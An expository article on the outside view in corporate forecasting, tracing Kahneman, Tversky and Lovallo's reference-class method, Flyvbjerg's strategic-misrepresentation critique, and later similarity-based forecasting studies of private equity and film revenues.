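# The outside view in corporate strategy: Lovallo, Kahneman and forecasting from similar cases

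## The inside view and the outside view before 2003

The outside view is a way of forecasting a project from the results of similar past projects instead of from the project's own plan. A company that wants to build a chemical plant would first find out what similar plants ended up costing and how long they took, before turning to its own budget and schedule. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the idea in the 1970s, during research on errors of judgment that later brought Kahneman a Nobel Prize in economics. Dan Lovallo, who studies business strategy, joined Kahneman in applying it to firms in 1993. Ten years later they presented it to executives in "Delusions of Success", an article in the *Harvard Business Review*.

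### The curriculum project

Kahneman traced the idea to a failure of his own. In the 1970s he convinced officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum in judgment and decision making. To write it, he put together a team of experienced teachers, some of his psychology students, and Seymour Fox, dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education and an expert in curriculum development. Kahneman recalled in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after meeting every Friday afternoon for about a year, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. He then asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to give the ministry a finished draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

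Kahneman next asked Fox how much longer other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing had needed from the same stage. Fox knew the history of several. About 40% of them had never finished. Of the rest, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. Hoping for better news, Kahneman asked how the present team compared, and Fox rated it below average, though not by much. The group debated this for a few minutes and then carried on as before. They finished the book eight years later. By then Kahneman had left the country and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used the book.

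The first estimates are an example of the inside view, a forecast built from the plan and details of the project itself. The team knew how many chapters it meant to write and how long the first two had taken, and it extrapolated. But the first chapters were the easy ones, and nobody could have foreseen the particular divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that lay ahead. Fox's answer about the other teams is an outside view, a forecast built from the results of similar past cases. Those teams form the reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a project. Kahneman and Tversky called the error in the first estimates the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate a plan's time, cost and risk.

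"Outside" describes the data, so a member of the team can supply an outside view. Fox was on the team, and minutes earlier he had written down an estimate of roughly two years, like everyone else. "There was no contact between something he knew and something he said," Kahneman remarked in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking* (2007), a seminar for technology executives. When someone in the audience suggested that Fox had been tactful, Kahneman replied that Fox really had not made the connection.

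The reference class supplies a baseline prediction, Kahneman's term for the prediction you would make about a case if you knew only its category. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, your best guess of her height is the average for women there. If you then learn that her son plays center for his high school basketball team, you adjust upward from that average. Fox's remark that the team was a little below par called for a similar adjustment, downward from a baseline that was already poor.

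The story is weak evidence that the outside view forecasts well. It concerns one project and one man's memory of some others, and Kahneman himself called the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year figure a fluke. He also told the seminar that he had repeated the story so often that he could not say whether he remembered the event or his retellings of it. The story is better evidence that an expert can have all the statistics he needs and not use them, and that a group of specialists in judgment can hear those statistics and carry on regardless.

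### Two kinds of information

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) made the general argument in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. They separated singular information, which is evidence about the particular case, from distributional information, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. For a publisher predicting a new novel's sales, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of other novels are distributional. For a doctor estimating how long a patient will live, the medical history is singular and the population statistics are distributional. Most forecasters have some of each. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely heavily on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, and they considered this "perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction".

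In planning, the error takes the form of what Kahneman and Tversky called an internal approach, in which the planner studies the components of the job and asks what might go wrong with each. This tends to produce underestimates because a building finishes on time only if the materials arrive, no strike breaks out, the weather holds, and so on. The planner sets aside each disturbance because it is unlikely, but the chance that at least one will happen can be large. Suppose there are ten possible disturbances, independent of one another, each with a 5% chance. The probability of escaping all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of trouble. With twenty such disturbances, the chance of trouble is 64%. People are poor at estimating these combined probabilities intuitively. Adding a margin for slippage seldom fixes the estimate, because people start from the original figure and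 do not move far enough away from it.

A planner who takes an external approach asks how long similar projects usually take, without trying to predict how this one will fail. Past completion times already include the delays caused by strikes, storms and problems that nobody would have thought to list.

Wishful thinking explains some of the planning fallacy, but Kahneman and Tversky held that it cannot explain all of it, because people often underestimate time and cost even when they are penalized for doing so. Familiarity is part of the cause. The more people know about a project, or the more deeply they are involved in it, the more ways they see that it differs from others, so it looks unique and statistics about similar projects look irrelevant. Taking the outside view requires people to set aside things they know and see themselves as a point in a distribution, and Kahneman told the seminar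 that people hate doing this.

The wording of the question also affects whether forecasters think of the reference class. An engineer asked what a new product will cost to develop adds up components. Asking by what percentage the cost will exceed the budget is equivalent, but it is likely to make the same engineer think of other products and their overruns.

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that hardly any distributional information exists for some problems, such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukemia. They made the modest claim that, where the data do exist, the method offers some protection against completely unrealistic predictions.

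Kahneman and Tversky also cited studies showing that people are overconfident in their estimates. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the true figure, that figure should fall outside the range 2% of the time. In these studies, it typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, and their ranges were about as wide as they should have been. They see the same patterns repeatedly and learn within a day what followed, so they have a sense of how outcomes are distributed. Few people planning a factory or a merger have that kind of experience.

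### Regression toward the mean

A forecaster who has both kinds of information must decide how to combine them. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of an editor who has just read the manuscript of a novel and says that only one in twenty books of this type published in recent years impressed him more. If someone then asks him to predict the novel's sales, he will probably place it in the top 5% of sales, matching his prediction to his impression.

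That would be right only if his impressions tracked sales perfectly. If they had no connection with sales, his best guess for every book would be the average for its category, however much he admired it. Real editors fall somewhere between, so their prediction for a book that impressed them should be above the average but below what the impression alone would suggest. How far below depends on predictability, which is how closely forecasts of this kind have matched results, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). In forecasting, moving an estimate toward the class average is called regression toward the mean, and the lower the predictability, the further the estimate has to move.

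The same thing happens with repeated performances. Firms that did exceptionally well last year will probably do less well as a group this year, even if nothing has gone wrong inside them. Some of their success was luck, which does not reliably repeat. Firms that did badly will, on average, improve for the same reason.

Kahneman and Tversky conceded that predictions made this way stay close to the average and will almost never identify a runaway best-seller. But they argued that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional successes only by wrongly marking many other books as exceptional, and that in most situations these false alarms do too much harm. A publisher can still bet on a book that is unlikely to succeed, as long as the price reflects the odds.

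In 1977 they turned this sound reasoning into a five-step procedure, a forerunner of the one in "Delusions of Success", and said that nobody had yet evaluated the procedure systematically.

### Timid choices and bold forecasts

By 1993 the internal and external approaches had their present names, though Kahneman and Lovallo remember the naming differently. Kahneman wrote in his account of the curriculum project that he and Tversky had labeled the two views. Lovallo said on the McKinsey podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’* that he and Kahneman came up with the terms in about 1993. The distinction itself appears in the 1977 report in different words. Lovallo also thinks the name was a mistake, because executives hear "outside view" and think of an outside party, when he and Kahneman meant statistical data.

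Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) applied the argument to organizations and added an account of excessive caution. Decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, so they neglect the statistics of earlier plans and forecast too optimistically. They also consider each gamble apart from all the others the firm will take, which makes them too afraid of losing it. Kahneman and Lovallo thought it should be obvious that, when both views are applied with equal skill, "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate" (quoted in Tetlock and Mellers, *The Great Rationality Debate*, 2002).

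The timidity is less obvious, but Tetlock and Mellers retell a story from the economist Richard Thaler that illustrates it. Thaler asked 25 executives, each in charge of a different division of one large firm, whether they would accept a project with an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million. Three said yes. He then asked the chief executive whether he would like to have all 25 projects, and he nodded enthusiastically. The chief executive was right, because each project is worth half a million dollars on average, so the 25 together are worth $12.5 million. If the projects are independent, the firm loses money overall only when eight or fewer succeed, which has a probability of about 5%. The 22 refusals would have cost the firm $11 million in expected profit.

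The story could be about careers, because a division head whose single project fails may lose his job before the next one, and refusing could be quite sensible for him. People also isolate gambles when no career is at stake. Rabin and Bazerman (2019) recount in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* how a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson turned down a single coin flip that would win him $200 or lose him $100, but said he would gladly take a hundred of them. He would lose money on the hundred only if he lost at least 67 flips. Rabin and Bazerman put the chance of that at 1 in 700, but the binomial distribution gives about 1 in 2,300.

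An experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, described by Rabin and Bazerman, suggests that this is an error rather than just a preference for safety. Participants faced two decisions on the same page. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular choices give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular options together give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When later experimenters offered the combined gambles directly, no one chose the worse one.

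Pooling risks works only when the gambles are reasonably independent and no single loss is ruinous, so 25 projects that all depend on the same oil price are not much safer than one. Kahneman and Lovallo returned to risk pooling many years later in "Your company is too risk-averse". According to a co-author looking back in McKinsey's *What I learned from Daniel Kahneman*, the article's lesson is that the riskiness of an individual project matters less than what the project adds to the risk of the whole company.

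Collins (2018), in *Opposing biases*, complains that a theory with one bias for boldness and another for caution can explain almost anything after the fact: one can blame overconfidence if a gamble went badly, and loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more keenly than gains, if nobody took it. The complaint is fair against a single anecdote, but the two errors enter at different stages and can be measured separately. Researchers can measure optimism by comparing forecasts with results. To measure timidity, they can test whether people refuse good bets whose odds they already know, as Thaler's executives did, since these bets require no forecast.

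Because the errors occur at different stages and have opposite effects, they can also cancel out. Suppose a project will either gain $1.6 million or lose $1 million, and the manager counts each dollar lost as two. (People weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains on average, according to a lecture by Kahneman described in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *Optimism as a source of danger*.) Suppose the inside view also raises the manager's estimate of the chance of success by ten percentage points. Project A, whose true chance of success is 50%, is worth taking, while Project B, at 35%, is not. The table gives the value the manager would place on each, in millions of dollars.

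| How the manager decides | Project A (good) | Project B (bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic forecast, losses count double | +0.16, accept | −0.38, reject |
| Accurate forecast, losses count double | −0.20, reject | −0.74, reject |
| Optimistic forecast, losses count once | +0.56, accept | +0.17, accept |
| Accurate forecast, losses count once | +0.30, accept | −0.09, reject |

A manager who makes both errors gets both decisions right. If only the forecasts are corrected, the firm turns down project A, which would have made it money, and if only the timidity is corrected, it wrongly accepts project B. A company that adopts the outside view for its forecasts but still judges each project as though it were the only one may therefore invest too little.

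The errors are still worth correcting, because they cancel only if they happen to be about the same size. If the inside view adds thirty percentage points instead of ten, project B appears to have a 65% chance of success, and even a manager who counts losses double will approve it.

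## "Delusions of Success", 2003: the diagnosis and the five-step method

Most large business ventures disappoint the people who approved them. Plants open late and over budget, mergers fail to pay off, and new products miss their sales targets. In "Delusions of Success", Lovallo and Kahneman argued that most major initiatives fail because executives approve them on biased forecasts and so overestimate the odds of success. They rejected the explanation that firms take these risks knowingly because a few big successes pay for many failures.

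They blamed optimism, anchoring, competitor neglect and pressure inside organizations. They also broadened the planning fallacy to include overestimating a plan's benefits.

### Where the bias comes from

Ordinary optimism can spoil a forecast even when no money is at stake. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which psychology students gave predictions, meant to be realistic, of when they would finish their honors theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 days longer than they had predicted, and 70% finished late. Similarly, an analysis of start-ups in many industries found that more than 80% missed their market-share targets.

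Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. In one study that Flyvbjerg and colleagues recount, experienced real estate brokers valued a house after visiting it and reading a ten-page booklet about it. The booklets differed only in the listing price, which the researchers had randomly raised or lowered by up to 11%. The brokers' valuations followed the listing price, but the brokers insisted that it had made no difference. A company's plan for a project always serves as an anchor, and the usual contingency allowance does not make up for it. Eurotunnel, which built the tunnel under the English Channel, told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but the tunnel cost twice the forecast.

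Competitor neglect means planning as if rivals will not respond or are not making similar plans. Several firms may see the same growing market and each build enough capacity to serve a large part of it. Colin Camerer and Lovallo studied this kind of crowding in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). In each round of their experiment, players decided independently whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight firms. The experimenters ranked the entrants. The top-ranked entrants, up to the number the market had room for, shared $50, with higher ranks getting more, and every other entrant lost $10. In a market with room for four, the successful entrants received $20, $15, $10 and $5. If nine players entered that market, the five surplus entrants lost $50 between them, so the entrants as a group broke even.

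In some rounds the ranking was random, and in others it depended on the players' scores in a quiz or a set of puzzles. The payoffs were the same, so a taste for gambling would have affected both kinds of round equally. But players entered more often when the ranking depended on skill. The effect was stronger in sessions whose players had volunteered after learning that skill would matter.

This is good evidence of overconfidence, but it only partly supports competitor neglect. Camerer and Lovallo also asked players to forecast the number of entrants, and many entered while expecting the group to lose money. These players were aware of their rivals but thought they were better than them. The volunteers, however, seem to have overlooked that the others had also come because they thought they were good at quizzes.

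Competition for a limited budget puts pressure on a company's divisions to make optimistic forecasts, because a manager who forecasts a modest return may lose funding to one who forecasts a large return. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, describes a survey in which 80% of responding financial officers at Fortune 500 firms thought that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. Some 37% attributed this to intent and 36% to inexperience, and 59% agreed that the people who evaluate such forecasts adjust them to correct for optimism. If they do, an honest forecast may get a good project rejected, which gives honest managers a reason to exaggerate too.

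### Disappointment without bias

Firms can expect disappointment even if nobody is optimistic. Rasmusen imagined a manager whose staff estimate the value of possible projects, and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. The manager accepts only projects that look better than what the firm already does. A project can look very good because it is very good or because the staff overestimated it, so the accepted projects include more than their share of overestimates. The underestimates are mostly among the projects he rejects, where nobody discovers the mistake.

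Suppose the firm's present business is worth 100, and new projects are worth 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The staff's errors in estimating those projects also have a standard deviation of 15. If both distributions are normal, the best guess of a project's true value is halfway between its estimate and 90. A project estimated at 120 is therefore worth 105 on average. The manager should accept it, since 105 is more than 100, but should expect it to fall 15 short of the forecast. He should turn down any project estimated below 110.

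The effect is large even with only a few alternatives. Smith and Winkler (2006), quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, consider three alternatives that are all worth zero. The estimates of their value are unbiased and have a standard deviation of one. Someone who picks the alternative with the highest estimate will, on average, expect a value of 0.85 but get zero.

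A record of disappointing projects does not by itself prove that executives are deluded, but some of the evidence is hard to explain by selection. The psychology students did not pick their theses because the predicted completion dates looked good, and they still finished late. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also cite a Rand Corporation study of 44 chemical plants that used new processes and were owned by firms such as 3M, du Pont and Texaco. Construction cost more than twice the initial estimates. Selection might account for part of that, but the managers kept underestimating the final cost at each later stage. A fresh estimate made after the firm has chosen the plant should not repeat the chance underestimate that got the plant chosen, unless the estimators are anchored to the old figure.

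Rasmusen reports company data that fit neither explanation well. Of 57 new products and processes that a large firm developed between 1960 and 1965, 26 had optimistic forecasts, 25 had pessimistic ones, and six had forecasts within 10% of the result. He suggests that the unusual growth of the 1960s may have made sound forecasts look pessimistic. At the World Bank, the average forecast return on projects rose from 17% in 1968 to 29% in 1980, while later estimates of the actual returns averaged 16%, with no such trend. Rasmusen considers this consistent with selection, but the growing gap looks more like pressure. He mentions that an executive who wanted more lending may have driven the forecasts up.

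The dispute affects the diagnosis more than the remedy. Whether a high forecast comes from optimism or from lucky errors, the firm should move it toward the average for similar projects.

### The five steps

Lovallo and Kahneman's five-step method closely follows the procedure in the 1977 report. Jason Collins quotes it at length in his course notes, *The outside view*.

The forecaster begins by selecting a reference class. For a new film, this could be recent films in the same genre with similar actors and budgets. The choice is harder for a chemical company that wants to use a new processing technology in a plant making olefins, a group of basic petrochemicals. The novelty of the technology may affect the result more than the product does, in which case other chemical plants built with technology that was new at the time are a better class than the existing olefin plants its managers will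 probably think of. The class should be large enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable. Kahneman and Tversky had illustrated this trade-off with a new book. Books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but there may be only a few, and the new one could easily sell more or less than any of them. Hardcover novels are plentiful but too varied. Books on the same topic may be the best compromise.

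The second step is to find out how the results in the class were distributed. In the article's example, the comparable films took $40 million on average, 10% took less than $2 million, and 5% took more than $120 million. If records are incomplete, an average and a rough measure of the spread will do.

After establishing that distribution, the forecaster uses everything he knows about the new project to predict where it will fall. The studio executive in the example guesses $95 million.

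Fourth, he estimates predictability as a correlation between forecasts and actual outcomes. A company that has kept its old forecasts can calculate this correlation. Otherwise, the forecaster can compare his task with others whose predictability is known. The executive might believe that he predicts film sales better than sportscasters predict football scores but worse than meteorologists predict the temperature two days ahead. The article's example uses a correlation of 0.6.

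Kahneman and Tversky also offered a shortcut for this step. A publisher estimates how often he could tell which of two manuscripts would sell more copies, then doubles that proportion and subtracts one, so 80% becomes 0.6. They called this a crude approximation to the correlation. It understates the correlation if forecasts and results are normally distributed, because getting 80% of pairs right then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. People are also likely to err in the other direction, overestimating how predictable their field is because they remember the times when a strong first impression turned out to be right.

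The last step is to regress the intuitive forecast toward the class average. The article's formula for doing so is wrong.

### The formula runs backwards

As quoted in *The outside view*, Lovallo and Kahneman calculated the film's corrected sales, in millions of dollars, as 95 + 0.6 × (40 − 95) = 62. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula multiplies the wrong distance. It starts from the intuition and moves 60% of the way to the average. The forecaster should start from the average and move 60% of the way to the intuition:

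corrected forecast = class average + correlation × (intuitive forecast − class average)

Kahneman and Tversky used this rule in 1977 for a book that an expert expected to sell 12,000 copies, in a category that averaged 4,000. With a correlation of 0.6, the corrected forecast was 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. The same rule gives a forecast for the film of $40 million + 0.6 × $55 million = $73 million.

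The $11 million difference in the example is modest and on the cautious side. The printed formula is much less accurate with other correlations. The table gives the corrected forecast for the same film, in millions of dollars.

| Correlation | 1977 rule | Formula printed in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no predictive skill) | 40 | 95 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| 0.6 | 73 | 62 |
| 1 (perfect foresight) | 95 | 40 |

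Under the formula in "Delusions of Success", an executive with no ability to predict film sales would keep his guess of $95 million, and one who could predict them perfectly would discard his forecast. Lovallo and Kahneman correctly wrote in the text that less reliable predictions need more regression toward the mean, but a company that used the formula would correct its least reliable forecasts the least.

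The correction applies only if the forecaster matched his first guess to his impression, as the editor did with the novel. To check this, Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking him what share of the class would have impressed him more and what share did better than his forecast. If the shares are about equal, he matched his guess to his impression. If he had already made a cautious guess, applying the rule would correct it a second time.

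The rule moderates extreme forecasts in both directions, so it is not quite a cure for optimism, although the article presents it as one. If the executive had expected a film to take $10 million, the rule would raise the forecast to $22 million. The rule also does not correct a constant bias, because a correlation measures only whether forecasts and results rise and fall together. If a studio's forecasts were always exactly double the results, the correlation would be 1 and the rule would leave every forecast unchanged. A company with old records therefore needs to check the average error as well as the correlation.

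A single figure also doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. To estimate the range, Kahneman and Tversky multiply the width of the range for the class by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.4, knowing about the particular project narrows the range by only 8%. A correlation of 0.6 narrows it by 20%, and halving it takes a correlation of about 0.87. In the film example, 85% of the class falls between $2 million and $120 million, and a correlation of 0.6 would shrink that $118 million spread to about $94 million. This is only a rough guide, because the rule assumes a normal distribution and film sales are lopsided, with a few hits far above the average.

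Kahneman and Tversky had used the procedure enough to think it feasible, but without a systematic evaluation they offered it only as a set of suggestions.

### Cooked forecasts

All five steps assume that the forecaster wants to be right. Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor of planning at Aalborg University in Denmark, raised an objection in *Delusions of Success*, a comment with the same title as the article, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in December 2003. Flyvbjerg (2003) welcomed the outside view but argued that Lovallo and Kahneman had underrated "the deliberate 'cooking' of forecasts to get ventures started". They had mentioned the pressure to exaggerate, but he thought that giving in to it was deception, which is different from optimism. He later called this deception strategic misrepresentation.

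Flyvbjerg's evidence came from transport projects over 70 years. On average, urban rail lines cost 45% more than forecast and carried half the expected passengers, and the errors were as large at the end of the period as at the beginning. He argued that people learn from experience, so whole professions of specialist forecasters would not innocently make the same mistake for decades. He and his colleagues had compared technical, economic, psychological and political explanations, and the political one fitted best. If he was right, the outside view had a serious weakness, because executives who are deceiving others have little reason to use a better forecast, even though those who are fooling themselves will welcome one.

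In a published reply quoted in Flyvbjerg's *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021), Kahneman and Lovallo disputed, with good reason, the assumption that experts learn from their own and other people's mistakes. A large infrastructure project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to opening, so a planner learns the outcomes of few forecasts, and learns them late. Seymour Fox knew how long other curriculum teams had taken and still estimated about two years for his own team.

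But some of the people involved have admitted to deliberately low estimates, which poor learning cannot explain. A consultant told Flyvbjerg that when he asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low, the engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Flyvbjerg and Kahneman continued the argument in private. By Flyvbjerg's account, they agreed that both explanations are true and that deception matters more as the stakes and the political pressure rise. Kahneman wrote in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that errors in a project's first budget "are not always innocent".

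In a 2009 paper, Flyvbjerg, Massimo Garbuio and Lovallo treated delusion and deception as complementary explanations and worked out when each applies. Delusion is common where people get little feedback, and deception where the forecaster gains from an approval that someone else pays for. Weather forecasters get quick feedback and have no reason to lie, so their forecasts are good. Entrepreneurs who own their companies have little reason to deceive, since they would mostly be deceiving themselves, yet a third of them consider success certain when more than 80% of such ventures fail. Makers of computer games release titles often enough to know how long development takes, but they announce dates they will miss to discourage customers from buying a competitor's game. One-off concert halls and stadiums suffer from both delusion and deception.

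Two comparisons give this scheme some support. The same companies build chemical plants with new processes and ordinary ones, so the incentives are similar, but they build ordinary plants more often and forecast their costs better, which suggests that learning explains the difference. Rail and road projects differ in their incentives, because rail promoters compete for discretionary grants while road money usually arrives in a block. Cost overruns are about twice as large for rail as for roads, and rail planners forecast roughly double the actual ridership, whereas road forecasts show no such bias. In a study of 234 projects, deliberately slanted forecasts appeared as a main cause of error in 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Planners also get more practice with roads, however, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of incentives.

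The Sydney Opera House shows how deception and error can both add to an overrun. The published budget was 7 million Australian dollars and the final cost was 102 million. The architect's son said that the published figure was an eighth of the real budget, which politicians had kept quiet to win approval. If so, the real budget was about 56 million, and of the 95 million overrun, roughly 49 million was deception and 46 million was error or bad luck. This split depends on the word of the son, who was defending his father.

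Flyvbjerg and colleagues prescribe the outside view for delusion. For deception, they recommend making the people who propose a project pay for bad forecasts. Promoters should share the cost of overruns, bidders should carry financial risk, and private investors should put up at least a third of the capital without a government guarantee. Independent reviewers should examine the forecasts, and the worst cases may deserve criminal penalties. They also argue that reference class forecasting can help against both problems when the two are hard to tell apart. That seems right only if the promoter does not control the comparison, since someone willing to manipulate a budget can also pick a flattering reference class.

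The 2009 paper describes rules in which Britain's Department for Transport combined the remedies. The department required promoters to raise their cost estimates by a percentage based on the overruns of similar completed projects. For a road, the increase was 15% if the department would accept an even chance of exceeding the budget, and 32% if it would accept only a one-in-five chance. For rail, the increase for an even chance was 40%. Because these percentages come from the gap between past forecasts and results, they also correct for constant bias, which a correlation does not measure.

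The rules also dealt with promoters who might let the costs appear later. A local authority with a £100 million road scheme and a 15% increase would have a budget of £115 million, plus a risk allowance of half the increase, or £7.5 million. It would pay at least half of any overrun within that allowance and all of any overrun beyond it.

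## The 2012 tests: private-equity returns and film revenues

British transport planners could draw on many completed roads and railways, but an executive considering an unusual acquisition may know of only a handful of comparable deals, some much more similar to it than others. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) asked which analogies, or past cases compared with the present one, lead to the best decisions and how many a decision maker should use.

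The 2012 paper reports two studies, one of private-equity investors and one of film revenues. According to the abstract, using a reference class worked better in the first study than using a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. In the second, a new method called similarity-based forecasting predicted revenue better than regression models, which are formulas based on factors such as a film's budget.

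### Weighting cases by similarity

Similarity-based forecasting weights each past case's result by its rated similarity to the new case. It combines reference class forecasting with case-based decision theory, a model of choice that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed for situations where people cannot list the possible outcomes or assign them probabilities.

In *Case-Based Decision Theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) define a case as a problem, the act somebody chose and the result. The decision maker judges an act by the past cases in which someone chose it. He multiplies the value of each result by the similarity of the old problem to the new one, adds up the products, and picks the act with the highest total. The cases can come from other people's experience as well as his own.

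A total is no use as a forecast, because it grows with the number of cases. It can also rank acts differently from an average. Suppose a firm has made ten acquisitions that gained $1 million each and one joint venture that gained $6 million, all equally similar to its present problem. The total favors another acquisition, by 10 to 6, while the average favors a joint venture, by 6 to 1. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, describe a variant of the theory that scales the similarities so that they add up to one, which turns the total into an average. Similarity-based forecasting uses the average:

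forecast = Σ(similarity × result) / Σ(similarity)

Suppose a studio compares a new film with three earlier ones, whose similarities to it are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The earlier films earned $50 million, $30 million and $160 million. Multiplying each film's revenue by its similarity gives $40 million, $15 million and $32 million, which add up to $87 million. Dividing by the total similarity of 1.5 gives a forecast of $58 million. The table compares this with other ways of using the same three films.

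| Weights on the three films | Forecast ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Closest film only | 50 |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 58 |
| 0.9, 0.75, 0.6 | 73 |
| All equal | 80 |

The third row could come from a rater who ranks the films in the same order but gives them all higher similarity ratings. This raises the forecast by $15 million, so the forecast depends on how people use the rating scale as well as how they rank the films.

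The formula gives the plain average of the reference class if all the weights are equal, and a single analogy if all but one are zero. Choosing how many analogies to use therefore means choosing how quickly the weights fall as cases become less similar. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2011) show in *A similarity-based approach to prediction* that the formula is mathematically equivalent to kernel estimation, a statistical method that involves the same choice. The forecast depends on the luck of a few cases if the weights fall quickly, and includes cases that have little to do with the new one if they fall slowly. Gilboa and colleagues suggest learning the weights from the data by predicting each past case from the others and keeping the weights that give the smallest errors. In the film study, people supplied the similarity ratings.

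Similarity-based forecasting has no separate step for regression toward the mean, unlike the five-step method in "Delusions of Success". A weighted average always falls between the best and worst past results, so it restrains extreme forecasts. But how much it restrains them depends on the similarity ratings rather than on the accuracy of earlier forecasts.

### The private-equity study

Private-equity firms buy companies and try to sell them at a profit, usually several years later. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes how a group at one such firm forecast the return on a current investment from the bottom up, noting the steps and milestones needed to meet the targets. The median forecast was a return of about 50%. The group then filled out a table comparing the investment with categories of similar ones, including their relative quality and average returns. The median forecast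 was more than double the return on the most similar investments.

The journalist David Epstein gives different figures in his book *Range*, according to *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, a summary on the finance-training site A Simple Model. In this version, the investors forecast returns for a deal they were working on and for outside deals they had examined only superficially. They expected their own deals to return 50% more on average than the outside ones, although the deals were very similar. After hearing about the gap, they sharply lowered the forecasts for their own deals. Lovallo had expected the opposite, thinking that investors would estimate returns more accurately for deals they had researched exhaustively.

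The two versions do not agree. If the investors expected a 50% return on their own deals, and this was 1.5 times the return on similar deals, the similar deals returned about 33%. McKinsey's version implies less than 25%. The versions may use different averages or different comparison deals, or one of them may contain a mix-up between a return of 50% and a gap of 50%.

The abstract and these two accounts don't compare the forecasts with the returns the investors eventually earned. McKinsey Quarterly calls the outside-view forecast "more accurate", but a lower forecast is not necessarily more accurate. The study shows that the investors' forecasts were inconsistent, because they expected a return of about 50% from their own deal while believing that the most similar deals returned much less.

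Optimism probably explains the gap between the investors' forecasts and the returns on similar deals. Investors try to pick better-than-average deals, so some gap could be justified, but they would need remarkable skill to earn more than double the return on the most similar deals, as they typically forecast. How far they should have lowered their forecasts depends on how predictable returns are. If similar deals return 25% and the correlation between forecasts and results is 0.4, a forecast of 50% should come down to 25 + 0.4 × (50 − 25) = 35%. Some of the investors may have lowered their forecasts simply because a researcher had just pointed out the discrepancy.

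Both retellings compare a detailed plan with a set of similar deals, but the claim in the abstract is that a reference class works better than a few familiar analogies. The retellings therefore don't help much in answering the paper's question of how many analogies to use.

The psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross did check forecasts against results in an earlier experiment. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, report that 123 participants estimated how long they would take to complete a computer assignment. Those who first thought of similar situations were less optimistic, especially if they also described how those situations related to the assignment. Participants who recalled analogies were twice as likely to finish earlier than they had predicted. This is better evidence that comparison reduces optimism, although a computer assignment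 is very different from a corporate acquisition.

### The film study

The film study did compare forecasts with results. *Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013) used it to show executives a decision with a lot of money at stake. Films that opened in at least 600 theaters cost an average of $70 million to produce, and only three or four in ten broke even or made a profit. Studios usually chose them using executives' intuition, supplemented by a standard regression.

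The researchers instead surveyed ordinary moviegoers online. The moviegoers read a brief summary of a new film's plot, stars and other notable features, and rated its similarity to earlier films. The researchers then predicted the new film's revenue by averaging the earlier films' revenues, weighted by the ratings. Courtney and colleagues report that, across 19 wide releases, the predictions were on average "twice as accurate" as those from expert opinion and standard regression, which presumably means the errors were half as large. The method was particularly good at identifying films that would earn little.

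The moviegoers did not have to predict revenue, so they needed no knowledge of the film business. They also had no project to promote, which removed one opportunity for strategic misrepresentation.

Lovallo later gave a different figure on the McKinsey podcast, an average error of 25%. He said that raters compared each film with a reference class of 40 others, and needed only a poster and a line or two of description from the review site Metacritic. The researchers then added the ratings to a regression that already included variables such as the budget and whether it was an action film. The 25% figure measures how close this combined model came to the actual revenues, whereas the 2013 claim compares the errors of similarity-weighted averages alone with those of other methods.

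Lovallo called the 25% a "residual" error, a term that often refers to how well a regression fits the cases used to build it. That fit overstates how well the model would predict new cases, particularly when it was built from few. With 19 films, four variables unrelated to revenue would appear to explain about 22% of its variance on average. But Lovallo also said that he and his colleagues had made their predictions beforehand, so the 25% may be the error of genuine forecasts.

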